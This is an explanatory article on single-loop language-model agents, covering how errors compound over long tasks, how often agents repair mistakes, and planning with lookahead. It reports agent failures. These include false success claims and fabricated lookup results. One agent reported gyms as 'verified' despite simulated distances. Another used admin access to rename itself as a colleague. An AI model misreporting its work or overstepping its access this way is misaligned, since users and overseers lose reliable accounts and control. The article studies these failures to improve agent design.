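# Language-model agents that act on each output unchecked: why the design is weak and what structured designs add

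## What the bare loop does and what it leaves to the model

A language-model agent is a program that lets a large language model act on something outside itself, such as a customer database, a code repository or a robot. The model produces only text, so ordinary code has to pick the actions out of that text, carry them out and pass the results back. Engineers call this code the *harness*. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness.

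The smallest useful harness is a loop. It prompts the model for the next action, runs that action, appends the result to the conversation and repeats until the model stops requesting actions. A *bare loop* is a loop like this with no separate planner, no checker and no restriction on the actions. Engineers have added all three since 2022, with results ranging from no gain to large gains.

### One turn of the loop

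The whole control flow fits in ten lines of pseudocode:

```
messages = [instructions, tool_definitions, user_request]
for step in range(MAX_STEPS):
    reply = model(messages)
    messages.append(reply)
    if reply.tool_call is None:
        return reply.text
    name, arguments = parse(reply.tool_call)
    observation = run_tool(name, arguments)
    messages.append(observation)
return "step limit reached"
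```

Before the first turn, the message list holds the standing instructions (for a shop, its rules on cancellations and returns), a description of each tool the model may use, and the user's request. The model reads all of it and writes a reply, which may be only prose or may include a *tool call*, a request that the harness run a named function with given arguments, such as `get_order("A")`.

The harness then has to turn the reply into something executable. Early agents wrote their actions as plain text in an agreed pattern, and the harness searched the text for that pattern. Most current models support native function calling, which puts the function's name and arguments in a separate structured field. Other harnesses use a fixed layout. For example, Terminus 2, an agent for command-line work, prompts the model for a JSON object with an analysis, a plan, the commands to type and a flag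 for whether the task is complete. If the reply does not parse, the harness either ends the run or sends an error message back to the model. The pseudocode leaves out this choice, and real harnesses differ on it.

Once the harness has a function and arguments, it runs the function and returns an *observation* to the model, such as a database record, the output of a command, or an error. The harness appends the observation to the messages, so on the next turn the model also reads its latest call and the result. The sequence of actions and observations in a run is its *trajectory*.

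The harness treats the work as complete and ends the run when the model stops outputting actions or, in some designs, outputs an explicit "finish" action. The run also ends if it reaches a cap on steps or spending. The cap protects the budget, and it stops the run whether the task is nearly done or hopeless.

### An illustration: two orders and one jacket

The following case is invented, though its tools and rules resemble those of the retail domain that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built to test customer-service agents. A customer writes to an online shop: cancel order A unless it has already shipped, and return the jacket from order B, with the refund going to the card that paid for it. The customer has two cards on file. A bare loop might produce this trajectory:

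| Step | Tool call | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_order("A")` | status: pending; item: lamp; paid with: card_22 |
| 2 | `cancel_order("A")` | status: cancelled; refund to: card_22 |
| 3 | `get_order("B")` | status: delivered; items: jacket, scarf; paid with: card_71 |
| 4 | `return_items("B", ["jacket"], "card_22")` | status: return requested |
| 5 | none | (run ends) |

In its closing message, the agent tells the customer that order A is cancelled and that the refund for the jacket is on its way to the original card. The refund is actually going to the wrong card, because at step 4 the model used the card from order A, which had come up in the two steps before the model looked at order B. The return tool checks that the order has arrived, that the jacket belongs to it and that the card belongs to the customer. All three are true, so the call succeeds, and the observation at step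 4 is the same as it would have been with the right card.

The correct card number was already in the conversation, one line above the mistake. One line of code comparing the card in the call with the card on order B would have caught the error, but the loop has no place to run such a check. A run like this, in which the agent reports that it has completed the task but the environment shows that it hasn't, is a *false success*.

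Both shops and benchmarks leave gaps of this kind. Yao and colleagues built some of τ-bench's rules into its tools, which return an error if, for example, a payment method is missing from the customer's profile. They left other rules to the agent's reading of the policy. Their retail policy also allows refunds to the original payment method or an existing gift card, so an agent that refunded the jacket to a gift card would have ignored the customer's request without breaking any shop rule.

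### Four jobs and a memory

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) lists four kinds of work that the bare loop leaves to one model: choosing the strategy, choosing each action, formatting it, and judging whether the result is good enough.

Strategy is the order of work and the conditions on it. The customer's "unless it has already shipped" means that the model must read order A's status before cancelling, but that dependency exists only as words in the conversation. The position paper *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) argues that agent loops in general have no structural guard against running steps out of order, and that if the model changes its plan midway, the new plan silently replaces the old one. In one τ-bench run, a customer wanted to exchange two items. Under the policy, the exchange tool worked only once per order, so the agent should have collected all the items to be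 exchanged first. The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, exchanged one item straight away and could not then exchange the other.

Choosing an action includes choosing its arguments, which is where the agent in the illustration goes wrong. Yao and colleagues reviewed 36 failed GPT-4o runs in the retail domain by hand and attributed 55% of them to wrong arguments or wrong information given to the customer. Usually the agent had picked the right type of tool but filled in a field incorrectly.

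Models make more errors when they have to format their actions unaided. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo agents that wrote their actions as text made 6.34 calls per task naming customers, products, orders or items that did not exist, compared with 2.08 when they used native function calling. Much of the formatting work has since moved from the prompt to model training and interface design.

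The model judges at every turn whether an observation is satisfactory, and it also decides when to stop. In another τ-bench run, a customer wanted wrong addresses corrected in all their orders, and the agent stopped after checking one. The loop ended there because the pseudocode defines a run as finished when the model makes no tool call.

A fifth burden is memory. The bare loop keeps no record of the task apart from the transcript, so the model must work out from a growing list of messages which subtasks are complete, which attempts failed and which card belongs to which order. The harness resends the whole list every turn, which also makes long runs expensive.

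### Where the design came from

The loop in its present form goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which interleaves reasoning and actions. Before then, researchers mostly studied the two separately, prompting a model either to reason in steps without access to outside facts or to emit actions without reasoning about them.

The formal statement is short. At time *t* the agent has a context made of everything so far,

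*c<sub>t</sub>* = (*o*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *o*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *o<sub>t</sub>*),

where each *o* is an observation and each *a* an action, and a policy π(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *c<sub>t</sub>*) picks the next action. ReAct enlarges the set of possible actions *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of all language. An action from *L* is a "thought". It leaves the environment untouched and brings back no observation. All it does is lengthen the context, so that *c*<sub>*t*+1</sub> is *c<sub>t</sub>* plus the thought. A remark such as "order A is pending, so I can cancel it" is an action of this kind.

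For question answering, ReAct gave Google's PaLM-540B model three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string in it, and finish with an answer. On the fact-checking set FEVER, ReAct scored 60.9%, against 56.3% for step-by-step reasoning without actions, but on the multi-step questions of HotpotQA it scored 27.4% against 29.4%. In a hand-labelled sample of HotpotQA failures, invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures from pure reasoning and none of those from ReAct, while faulty reasoning accounted for 16% and 47% respectively. In ReAct's reasoning failures, the model often kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. The best HotpotQA score in the comparison, 35.1%, came from a hybrid in which a rule outside the model switched to a majority vote among 21 independent chains of reasoning if ReAct had no answer after seven steps.

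ReAct did much better on two interactive tasks, a text-based household game and a simulated web shop, where it beat trained agents by 34 and 10 percentage points. *ReAct* credits the interleaved thoughts, but *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the performance in the household game to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the task, and reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as synonyms, disrupted it. This is a serious objection to the prompting method, but much less of one to the loop itself, which is the part that came into wide use.

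Auto-GPT brought the bare loop to the public. Toran Bruce Richards released the program on March 30, 2023, weeks after GPT-4 came out. The user typed in a role, an objective and up to five goals, and GPT-4 split the work into subtasks and went through them with web browsing and file access. Auto-GPT became the top trending project on GitHub, but soon became known for getting stuck and repeating subtasks it had already attempted. By default, the user authorised its actions, which was the only outside check. A "continuous mode" removed that check. The project's documentation warned that in this mode the program might run forever or do things its user would never have authorised.

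The pattern is now standard. Wei surveyed 70 open-source agent projects and counted 42 that use it. Barbaste and colleagues found variations of it in all eleven coding harnesses they read. These ranged from mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines of Python with a single tool for running shell commands, to OpenAI's Codex, which has roughly 1.1 million lines. Most of the extra code in the large systems deals with things like safety, recovery, cost and user interface. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, drive household robots with a loop that has nearly the same structure as the pseudocode above.

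### In what sense the loop is open

Critics of agents often describe the bare loop as "open loop", a term from control engineering. An open-loop controller does not adjust to the results of its actions. A boiler on a timer, for example, heats the house for two hours whatever the temperature of the rooms, whereas a thermostat closes the loop by measuring the temperature and switching the heating on or off in response.

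By that standard the bare loop is closed, because the model receives observations and can respond to them. If the return tool had reported an error at step 4, the model would probably have tried again with a different card. But Wang and colleagues point out that an agent needs its environment to provide both the state of the world and a verdict on its last action. The message "Return requested" shows the shop's agent that the call ran, but not whether it did what the customer wanted. The only component that could check this is the model that made the mistake.

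Work is easier to check in software than in most environments, because a coding agent can run a test and get a pass or fail that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. But in a bare loop, the model chooses whether to run the test, and it can read a failure and still declare the task finished. In Wang and colleagues' robot system, the harness calls an evaluator after every manipulation, whether or not the model asks for one.

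For agents, *open loop* is best taken to mean acting without letting an independent measurement of the result change what happens next. Agents can be open loop to different degrees. A program that writes out all five steps for the shop in advance and runs them without looking at the results is open in the full engineering sense. It would try to cancel order A even if step 1 showed that the parcel had left. The bare loop is less open, because the model sees the status and can change course. It becomes properly closed only when something other than the model can stop the refund to the wrong card.

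### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on whether added structure helps comes from a few test suites, all of which score the outcome of a run regardless of what the agent reports.

*τ-bench* tests an agent with database tools and a written policy in conversations with a customer played by another language model, over 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. A run passes only if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent's replies contain the required information, so the jacket refund above would fail. The score can miss policy violations, such as skipping a required customer confirmation. Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

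*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a telecom support domain where the simulated customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode, and the agent has to talk the customer through using them. Code then checks the final state, for example whether the phone has service. Single-attempt success fell by around 20 points when agents had to guide a customer instead of operating every tool themselves.

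*SWE-bench Verified* consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and hidden tests check whether its change works and leaves the rest intact. OpenAI, which helped create the set, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports flawed tests or descriptions in 59.4% of 138 audited problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. In a separate check, every frontier model tested could reproduce some original fixes or problem texts from memory. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Comparing two harnesses around the same model is somewhat safer than comparing models, since both harnesses share whatever the model memorised, but tests that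 reject correct fixes still distort the result.

*Terminal-Bench 2.0* has 89 command-line tasks, including compiling code, training models and repairing system configurations. Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, describe each task as an instruction, an isolated container, a suite of tests and a reference solution. The benchmark's companion agent, Terminus 2, has no specialised tools and only sends keystrokes to a terminal, so the usual baseline is close to a bare loop. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), unmodified Terminus 2 with GPT-5.5 solved 21 of the 36 tasks set aside for development.

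## How small errors become failed runs

The agent in the shop example made one mistake in four tool calls, and the run failed. A longer task gives an agent more chances to make such a mistake. The number of runs that fail this way depends on how often the agent errs and how often it repairs the error before the run ends.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a task needs *N* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p* whatever happened on the others, and a single wrong step ruins the run. The run then succeeds with probability

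*P* = *p<sup>N</sup>*.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds on 90% of ten-step tasks, 61% of fifty-step tasks and 37% of hundred-step tasks. Its success rate falls below one half at 69 steps. If *p* is the probability of getting a step right, then for small error rates the success rate reaches one half at about 0.69 / (1 − *p*) steps. An agent with a tenth of the error rate can therefore do tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

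This is too pessimistic for a bare loop, because the model reads each observation and can go back and fix things. Let *q* = 1 − *p* be the chance that a step goes wrong, and let ρ be the share of errors that the agent later repairs. A step does no lasting harm if it is right, which has probability 1 − *q*, or if it is wrong and the agent repairs it, which has probability *q*ρ. Adding the two gives 1 − *q*(1 − ρ) for one step, and for the whole run

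*P* ≈ (1 − *q*(1 − ρ))*<sup>N</sup>*.

With a 3% error rate and 50 steps, the agent makes 1.5 errors per run on average. What becomes of the run depends heavily on ρ:

| Share of errors repaired (ρ) | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 0.93 | 0.90 |

Because *q* and 1 − ρ appear only as a product, repairing half of all errors has the same effect as making half as many. An agent that repaired nothing would need an error rate of about one in 475 steps to reach the 90% in the last row.

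### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives every run the same error rate, but real errors cluster in runs where the agent has misunderstood the task. Suppose nine runs in ten have a 1% error rate per step and the tenth has 21%. The average is still 3%, but with no repairs the chance of success over 50 steps is 0.54 instead of 0.22, because most of the errors occur in runs that would fail anyway.

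The formula also counts every unrepaired error as fatal and leaves out the extra steps that repairs take. Some errors do no harm, such as looking up an order the agent didn't need. The agent can err again while making a repair, but the effect is small if repairs are short. Three extra steps per error would lower the 0.48 in the table to about 0.45. Some errors cannot be repaired, since the agent cannot recall an email or, in many shops, a refund.

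Finally, ρ averages over very different errors. A model that makes a random error on a step may well get it right on a second try. If it gets a step wrong every time, trying again won't help, and *LEAD* (2026) points out that one such step can defeat even a majority vote among repeated attempts.

### Success rates on longer tasks

In survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, the *hazard* is the chance of failing in the next moment after surviving so far. The *p<sup>N</sup>* formula assumes a constant hazard, as a radioactive atom has. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that real agents behave this way. The data came from METR, a research organisation that had run agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and measured each task's length by how long a human needs to complete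 it.

In Ord's model, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time (its 50% time horizon) is a half-life, so doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The model also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about 0.32 of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord took the model's fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks which must all succeed, and that agents of the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. In the same data, the human success rate fell more slowly with task length than it would if the chance of failure per unit of time were constant.

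Gus Hamilton then tested the idea with the Weibull distribution, which has one more parameter:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)*<sup>k</sup>*).

Here *S*(*t*) is the chance of succeeding on a task of length *t*, and *s* sets the scale. The hazard is constant when *k* = 1, falls as the task goes on when *k* is below 1, and rises when *k* is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. These estimates persuaded Ord, who published a correction, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, in February 2026.

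The constant-hazard and Weibull curves differ greatly on tasks much longer or shorter than the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed on 6% of four-hour tasks under a constant hazard, and on 20% under a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6. On short tasks the Weibull curve predicts less success, and the length at which the agent is 99% reliable drops from 52 seconds to about 3 seconds. Ord adds that METR's own curve, which fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, gives a 99% horizon about twenty times longer. The 99% horizon can't be determined from these data.

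### Why a falling hazard may be an illusion

It is tempting to read *k* < 1 as a fact about what happens during a run, for example that an agent which has survived the first few steps has understood the task and is now unlikely to fail. But METR's curve compares different tasks, and tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks have an error rate of 0.5% per step and half have 5%, with a constant hazard in each:

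| Steps | Average success | Prediction from the 10-step rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 40 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 80 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The average falls more and more slowly although the hazard never changes within any task. At 80 steps nearly all the hard tasks have failed, so the average comes mostly from the easy ones. Ord warned of this effect in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can exactly reproduce any Weibull curve with *k* of 1 or less, and so can a mixture in which every task's hazard rises. Curves like METR's therefore cannot show that the hazard falls within a task, however precisely they are measured.

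Repeated runs of the same task give more information about how the hazard changes. If tasks differ a lot in difficulty, an agent's attempts at the same task tend to all pass or all fail. In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task 2<sup>1/*k*</sup> times as long, where *k* now describes the hazard within a task. This factor is two if the hazard is constant, more than two if it falls and less than two if it rises. Zhao applied this to METR's individual runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard, which is weaker than evidence against one. Many of the analyses suggested a rising hazard for the strongest models, but that result depends on which tasks are included. In METR's newer data release, it held for nine of ten models in the main analysis and for none when Zhao kept only the tasks with measured human times.

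All of this assumes that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested that assumption on chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next step. Each 48-step problem began with the same 24 steps as a shorter one, and Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole problem, and in 573 of 800 when another 24 followed. The drop also appeared on fresh problems and, at 48 and 96 steps, in a second model, gpt-oss-20b, where it was 31.5 percentage points. In Qwen3-8B, most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. In gpt-oss-20b, about half of it did. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, its error rate returned to roughly that of the short problem. These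 were arithmetic problems without tools, so the size of the effect in agents is still unknown, but a bare loop does lengthen its prompt on every turn.

### Agents that do worse than independence predicts

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) report in *Beyond pass@1* that success drops faster with task length than independent errors would explain. They ran ten open-weight models three times each on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, using both a ReAct loop and a variant with a memory scratchpad, for a total of 23,392 runs. In the plain loop, mean success was 76.3% on short tasks (up to 5 minutes of human time), 59.8% on medium tasks (5–30 minutes), 50.5% on long tasks (30–120 minutes) and 52.1% on very long tasks (over 120 minutes).

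The test for independence treats a medium task as two short ones and a long task as four. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 0.758<sup>4</sup>, or 33%, on long ones, but it succeeded on 22.2%. Mistral Nemo succeeded on 53.5% of short tasks, which predicts 28.6% on medium ones, but it succeeded on 12.1%.

Those two models are the clearest cases. Under the same assumption, and using the published success rates for all ten models, six fall below the prediction on medium tasks, one of them by a fraction of a point. On long tasks only Qwen3 30B and GLM-4.5 Air do, and GLM-4.5 Air's shortfall is well inside its error bars. The other eight do better than predicted under independence. The multipliers also favor the claim of fast decay, since a long task takes a human at least six times as long as a short one, and a larger multiplier would lower every prediction. Overall,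 success rates drop sharply at first and then level off, with a few models falling faster than *p<sup>N</sup>* over part of the range.

Khanal and colleagues attribute the fast decay to agents sticking to a wrong hypothesis once they have formed it. Persistence cannot be the whole explanation, because *p<sup>N</sup>* already assumes that a single error fails the run, and errors that cluster in the same runs raise the success rate. Success can drop below the prediction only if the steps of longer tasks are harder than those of short ones. One of their results suggests this, since the share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones.

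Longer tasks can make each step harder, as in Zhao's arithmetic chains, which pushes success below *p<sup>N</sup>*, while differences in difficulty among tasks push the average above it. A falling hazard across METR's whole task suite and unusually fast decay for Qwen3 30B can therefore both be real, but neither shows how the hazard changes within a single run. Human time is also a rough measure of the number of steps. Khanal and colleagues found that document tasks which take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. From short to very long tasks, average partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

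*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in a plain ReAct loop on chains of up to 20 subtasks against simulated web services, and also on each subtask alone. Multiplying the separate success rates predicted 41.4% success on the 20-subtask chains, but the models achieved 74.4%, excluding two test environments whose longest chains no model completed. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checks only the last subtask and the earlier ones that later steps depend on. Successful runs on the longest chains made a median of 14 tool calls, so the true *N* was below 20. The rest of the gap plausibly comes from clustering, since a model that copes with the early part of an environment tends to cope with the later part.

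### Where errors enter

Reading an agent's trajectories shows what went wrong in a run and when, which success rates by task length do not. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues annotated 1,794 runs of coding agents on Terminal-Bench by hand, covering more than 63,000 steps across seven models and three harnesses. Failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover. One suspected cause is that a bare loop picks each action without estimating where it leads. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) finds early mistakes of this kind even in fully predictable environments.

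*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that shows how an early error spreads. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. For the next 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, although two observations had contained evidence that something was wrong.

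To see how common this is, they traced 95 other failed runs back to the earliest error that led to the failure. In the 88 runs where they could compare the positions of the error and the visible failure, the median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the two was 67% of the run. Of the 95 errors, 42% were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as the result of a lookup the agent had never done.

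In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those 68 runs, no agent acted on the evidence. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to check a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but none of the responses in the sample fully removed the error. Typically, the agent made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief, so the agent fell into the same loop in a different form.

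Anthropic's Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, and there were no human annotators to compare against on the evidence and response figures. Human labels already existed for the decisive mistake in the 88 runs, which allows a partial check on the location of the error. Claude's location was within one step of the human one in 59% of the runs and earlier in 37 runs, as expected when looking for the first cause. All the systems were multi-agent, and in 10 runs the error was a manager agent passing its team a garbled or substituted version of the task, which cannot happen in a bare loop. Because every run in the sample had failed, the figures don't measure how often agents repair errors and go on to succeed.

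Errors can also come late in a run. Of the 219 failed 20-subtask runs in the remaining *APIFlow-Bench* environments, 169 left the simulated services in the correct final state and failed only because the agent then returned a wrong or incomplete answer. Nearly all of these came from two environments, so the figure may reflect those tasks more than it reflects agents in general.

### How often agents repair their own errors

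A repair rate needs a sample that includes successful runs. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, built one called ReInBench from 1,259 runs of agents that operate websites and desktop applications. Two language models marked the errors and three researchers checked every label. Of 1,403 errors, the agents repaired 725 without outside help, which is the ρ of 0.52 in the first table. The rate varied with the model and the setting:

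| Model and tasks | Errors repaired |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop and browser | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop and browser | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop and browser | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning), web | 32.8% |

All four models are well behind the current frontier. The gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5 also held on the tasks where all three desktop agents made errors. Successful repairs took a median of two steps on the desktop tasks and three on the web tasks, though the slowest took 78. When an agent recognised its error, it usually did so within about a step, but the time it then took to correct the error varied much more. After repairing one error, agents repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of those of a different type.

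Runs in which the agent repaired every error completed the task 60.0% of the time, compared with 20.6% when it repaired none and 18.0% when it repaired some. Under the simple formula, these rates would be 100%, zero and zero. The 40% of fully repaired runs that still failed must have failed for some other reason, perhaps an error that the annotators missed or a step limit. Some runs succeeded without any repairs, so some unrepaired errors did not matter. Errors are probably easier to repair on easier tasks, in which case the gap between 60.0% and 20.6% overstates the effect of repair.

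Smaller models repair far fewer of their errors. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) used GPT-5.6 Terra to judge the steps of Qwen3-8B on τ²-Bench and on the multi-turn part of BFCL-v3, a function-calling benchmark. About 19.5% of steps contained an error, and the agent recovered from 18.7% of those. It corrected all its errors in 14.2% of the runs that had any, and in only 3.4% of such runs on τ²-Bench. By the formula, at these rates half of all runs would have an unrepaired error after four steps. Part of the difference from ReInBench arises because ReInBench treats a string of failed attempts at one thing as a single error, whereas Li and Cai count every wrong step. Even so, an 8-billion-parameter model that errs on one step in five is unlikely to succeed at a long task in a bare loop.

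### What a harness can change

The task mostly fixes *N*. A harness can act on the other terms: how often the agent errs, how often something detects the error, and how much damage the error does first. The first of these is *q*. The other two make up ρ, and a small extension of the formula separates them. Suppose that something detects an error with probability *d*, after *D* steps, and that on each of those steps there is a chance *h* that the error passes beyond repair, because the agent sends a message, say, or builds later work on a false belief. Then, if every error caught in time gets repaired,

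ρ = *d*(1 − *h*)*<sup>D</sup>*.

With 50 steps, *q* = 0.03, *d* = 0.9 and *h* = 0.05, the same detector gives very different results depending on when it runs:

| Steps before detection (*D*) | Errors repaired (ρ) | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a check at the end of a run can be accurate and still save few runs. The formula also assumes that detection leads to repair, but detection never fully led to repair in the 95 failed runs. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the brief or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated the mistake.

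In the shop, a refund tool that accepted only the card on the order would lower *q*, because the model could no longer choose the wrong card. Code that compared the model's chosen card with the card on the order before the call would not change *q*, but it would catch the error at *D* = 0, before the money left the shop's account. Checking the accounts the same way the next morning would be just as accurate, but the refund would already have gone to the wrong card.

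## Choosing one action at a time, and looking ahead

An agent can avoid some errors by estimating where an action leads before taking it. The bare loop has no step for this. The model names an action and the harness runs it. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* argues that such an agent is greedy, meaning it takes whichever action looks best at the moment, and that better judgment of single steps cannot make up for this on long tasks.

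### The greedy policy and its traps

Let *s* be the current state of the task, *T*(*s*, *a*) the state that action *a* leads to, and *r* a score for a single step. The greedy policy is

π<sub>greedy</sub>(*s*) = arg max<sub>*a*</sub> *r*(*s*, *a*, *T*(*s*, *a*)).

It picks the action whose own step scores highest and ignores everything that could happen afterwards.

Suppose a customer of the online shop wants to exchange two items from one order, the jacket for a larger one and the scarf for a blue one. The shop allows only one exchange call per order, but that call can cover several items. Two larger jackets are in stock and the agent has their item numbers, but it hasn't looked up the scarf yet. Each exchanged item is worth one point.

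| First action | Points now | Best next step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange for the black jacket | 1 | none, the order's one exchange is gone | 1 |
| Exchange for the navy jacket | 1 | none, the order's one exchange is gone | 1 |
| Look up the blue scarf | 0 | exchange both items in one call (2 points) | 2 |

The greedy agent exchanges the jacket and finishes with one point out of two. An action like this, which scores well now but leads to a worse outcome than an alternative would, is a *myopic trap*. GPT-4o fell into the same trap in the τ-bench run where it exchanged the first item immediately.

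### Three propositions and what they assume

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* proves three results for environments where every action has one certain outcome. The agent ranks actions by a fixed score *u*(*s*, *a*), and the proofs hold even if this score contains no information about later rewards.

Greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad. For any state where the score prefers action *a* to action *b*, there is a possible environment in which *a* leads to a dead end and *b* leads to a state whose next step gives a reward of *M*. The greedy agent gets nothing there and misses out on *M*, which can be arbitrarily large.

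Searching more widely with the same score does not fix this. Beam search keeps the best *B* partial runs instead of one, ranked by their total score so far. In the shop, a beam of two would keep both jackets and drop the scarf lookup. In the general proof, *B* + 1 decoy actions score 1 and the right action scores 0, so the beam discards the right action before any reward appears. The argument needs at least as many decoys as the beam has places, so if the agent only ever has eight options, a beam of eight drops nothing at the first step. Still, *SGG-ReflAct* (2026) found a similar weakness in practice when a model searched over plans and scored them itself, with no check against the environment. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, beam search succeeded on 26.5% of tasks, and a greedy search with a similar number of model calls succeeded on 27.0%.

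Looking one step further can be enough. If the agent can run each candidate action and the action after it through the true transition function *T*, it sees that *b* pays *M* and chooses it. This assumes an exact simulator, accurate rewards and a payoff close enough to see. An appendix covers the case where the payoff lies further away. For an agent that adds up the rewards of the next *k* steps, counting the candidate action as the first, some tasks of *H* steps cost it at least

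*R*<sub>max</sub> · ⌊(*H* − 1)/(*k* + 1)⌋

compared with the best policy, where *R*<sub>max</sub> is the largest reward for a single step. An agent that looks two steps ahead in a 50-step task can therefore miss 16 such rewards.

So every fixed depth of lookahead also fails in some environment, and the claim that one step of lookahead has a better worst case holds only for the class of environments in the proof. The failures in the propositions come from the score the agent uses to rank actions. An agent whose score equalled the total reward obtainable after each action would choose perfectly while still picking one action at a time. The proofs don't show how far a real model's preferences fall short of that score, or how often real tasks contain traps.

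### How lookahead works

A basic version scores each candidate with one equation. In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025), one model call proposes actions, another predicts the immediate reward *r*′ and the next observation *o*′, and a third estimates the value *V* of everything after that:

*Q*(*o*, *a*) = *r*′ − λ + γ*V*(*o*′).

Here λ is a small penalty for each step and γ discounts later rewards. With λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, exchanging a jacket is worth 1 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.9 and looking up the scarf is worth 0 − 0.1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.7, so the agent looks up the scarf.

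FLARE, the method that *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* introduces, looks deeper and repeats the procedure at every turn:

1. A language model proposes a few candidate actions for the current state, at most eight by default.
2. The harness simulates what follows from the candidates, up to three steps deep.
3. A language model compares several simulated runs and gives each one a score.
4. The harness passes each score back to all the actions on that run, so the value of a first action is the average score of the runs that began with it.
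5. The agent executes the first action with the highest value and discards the rest of the simulated run.
6. The procedure starts again from the state that results.

The default budget is 16 simulations per decision, and Monte Carlo tree search decides how to spend them. At each state, the next simulation follows the action with the largest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c*√(ln *N*(*s*) / (*N*(*s*, *a*) + 1)),

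where *Q* is the action's average score so far, *N*(*s*) the number of simulations through the state, *N*(*s*, *a*) the number that took the action, and *c* = 1.4. Suppose ten simulations have passed through a state. One action has an average of 0.6 over seven tries and another has 0.4 from a single try. The formula gives 1.35 for the first and 1.90 for the second, so the next simulation goes to the action that the search knows less about.

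Step 5 limits the damage from a wrong score because the agent can revise its plan after seeing the real result. On ALFWorld, a text-based household game, a tree search that committed to its whole plan succeeded on 73.5% of tasks, while FLARE succeeded on 77.8%. The difference is only about nine of the 200 tasks, which is weak evidence for replanning.

### Traps in knowledge-graph questions

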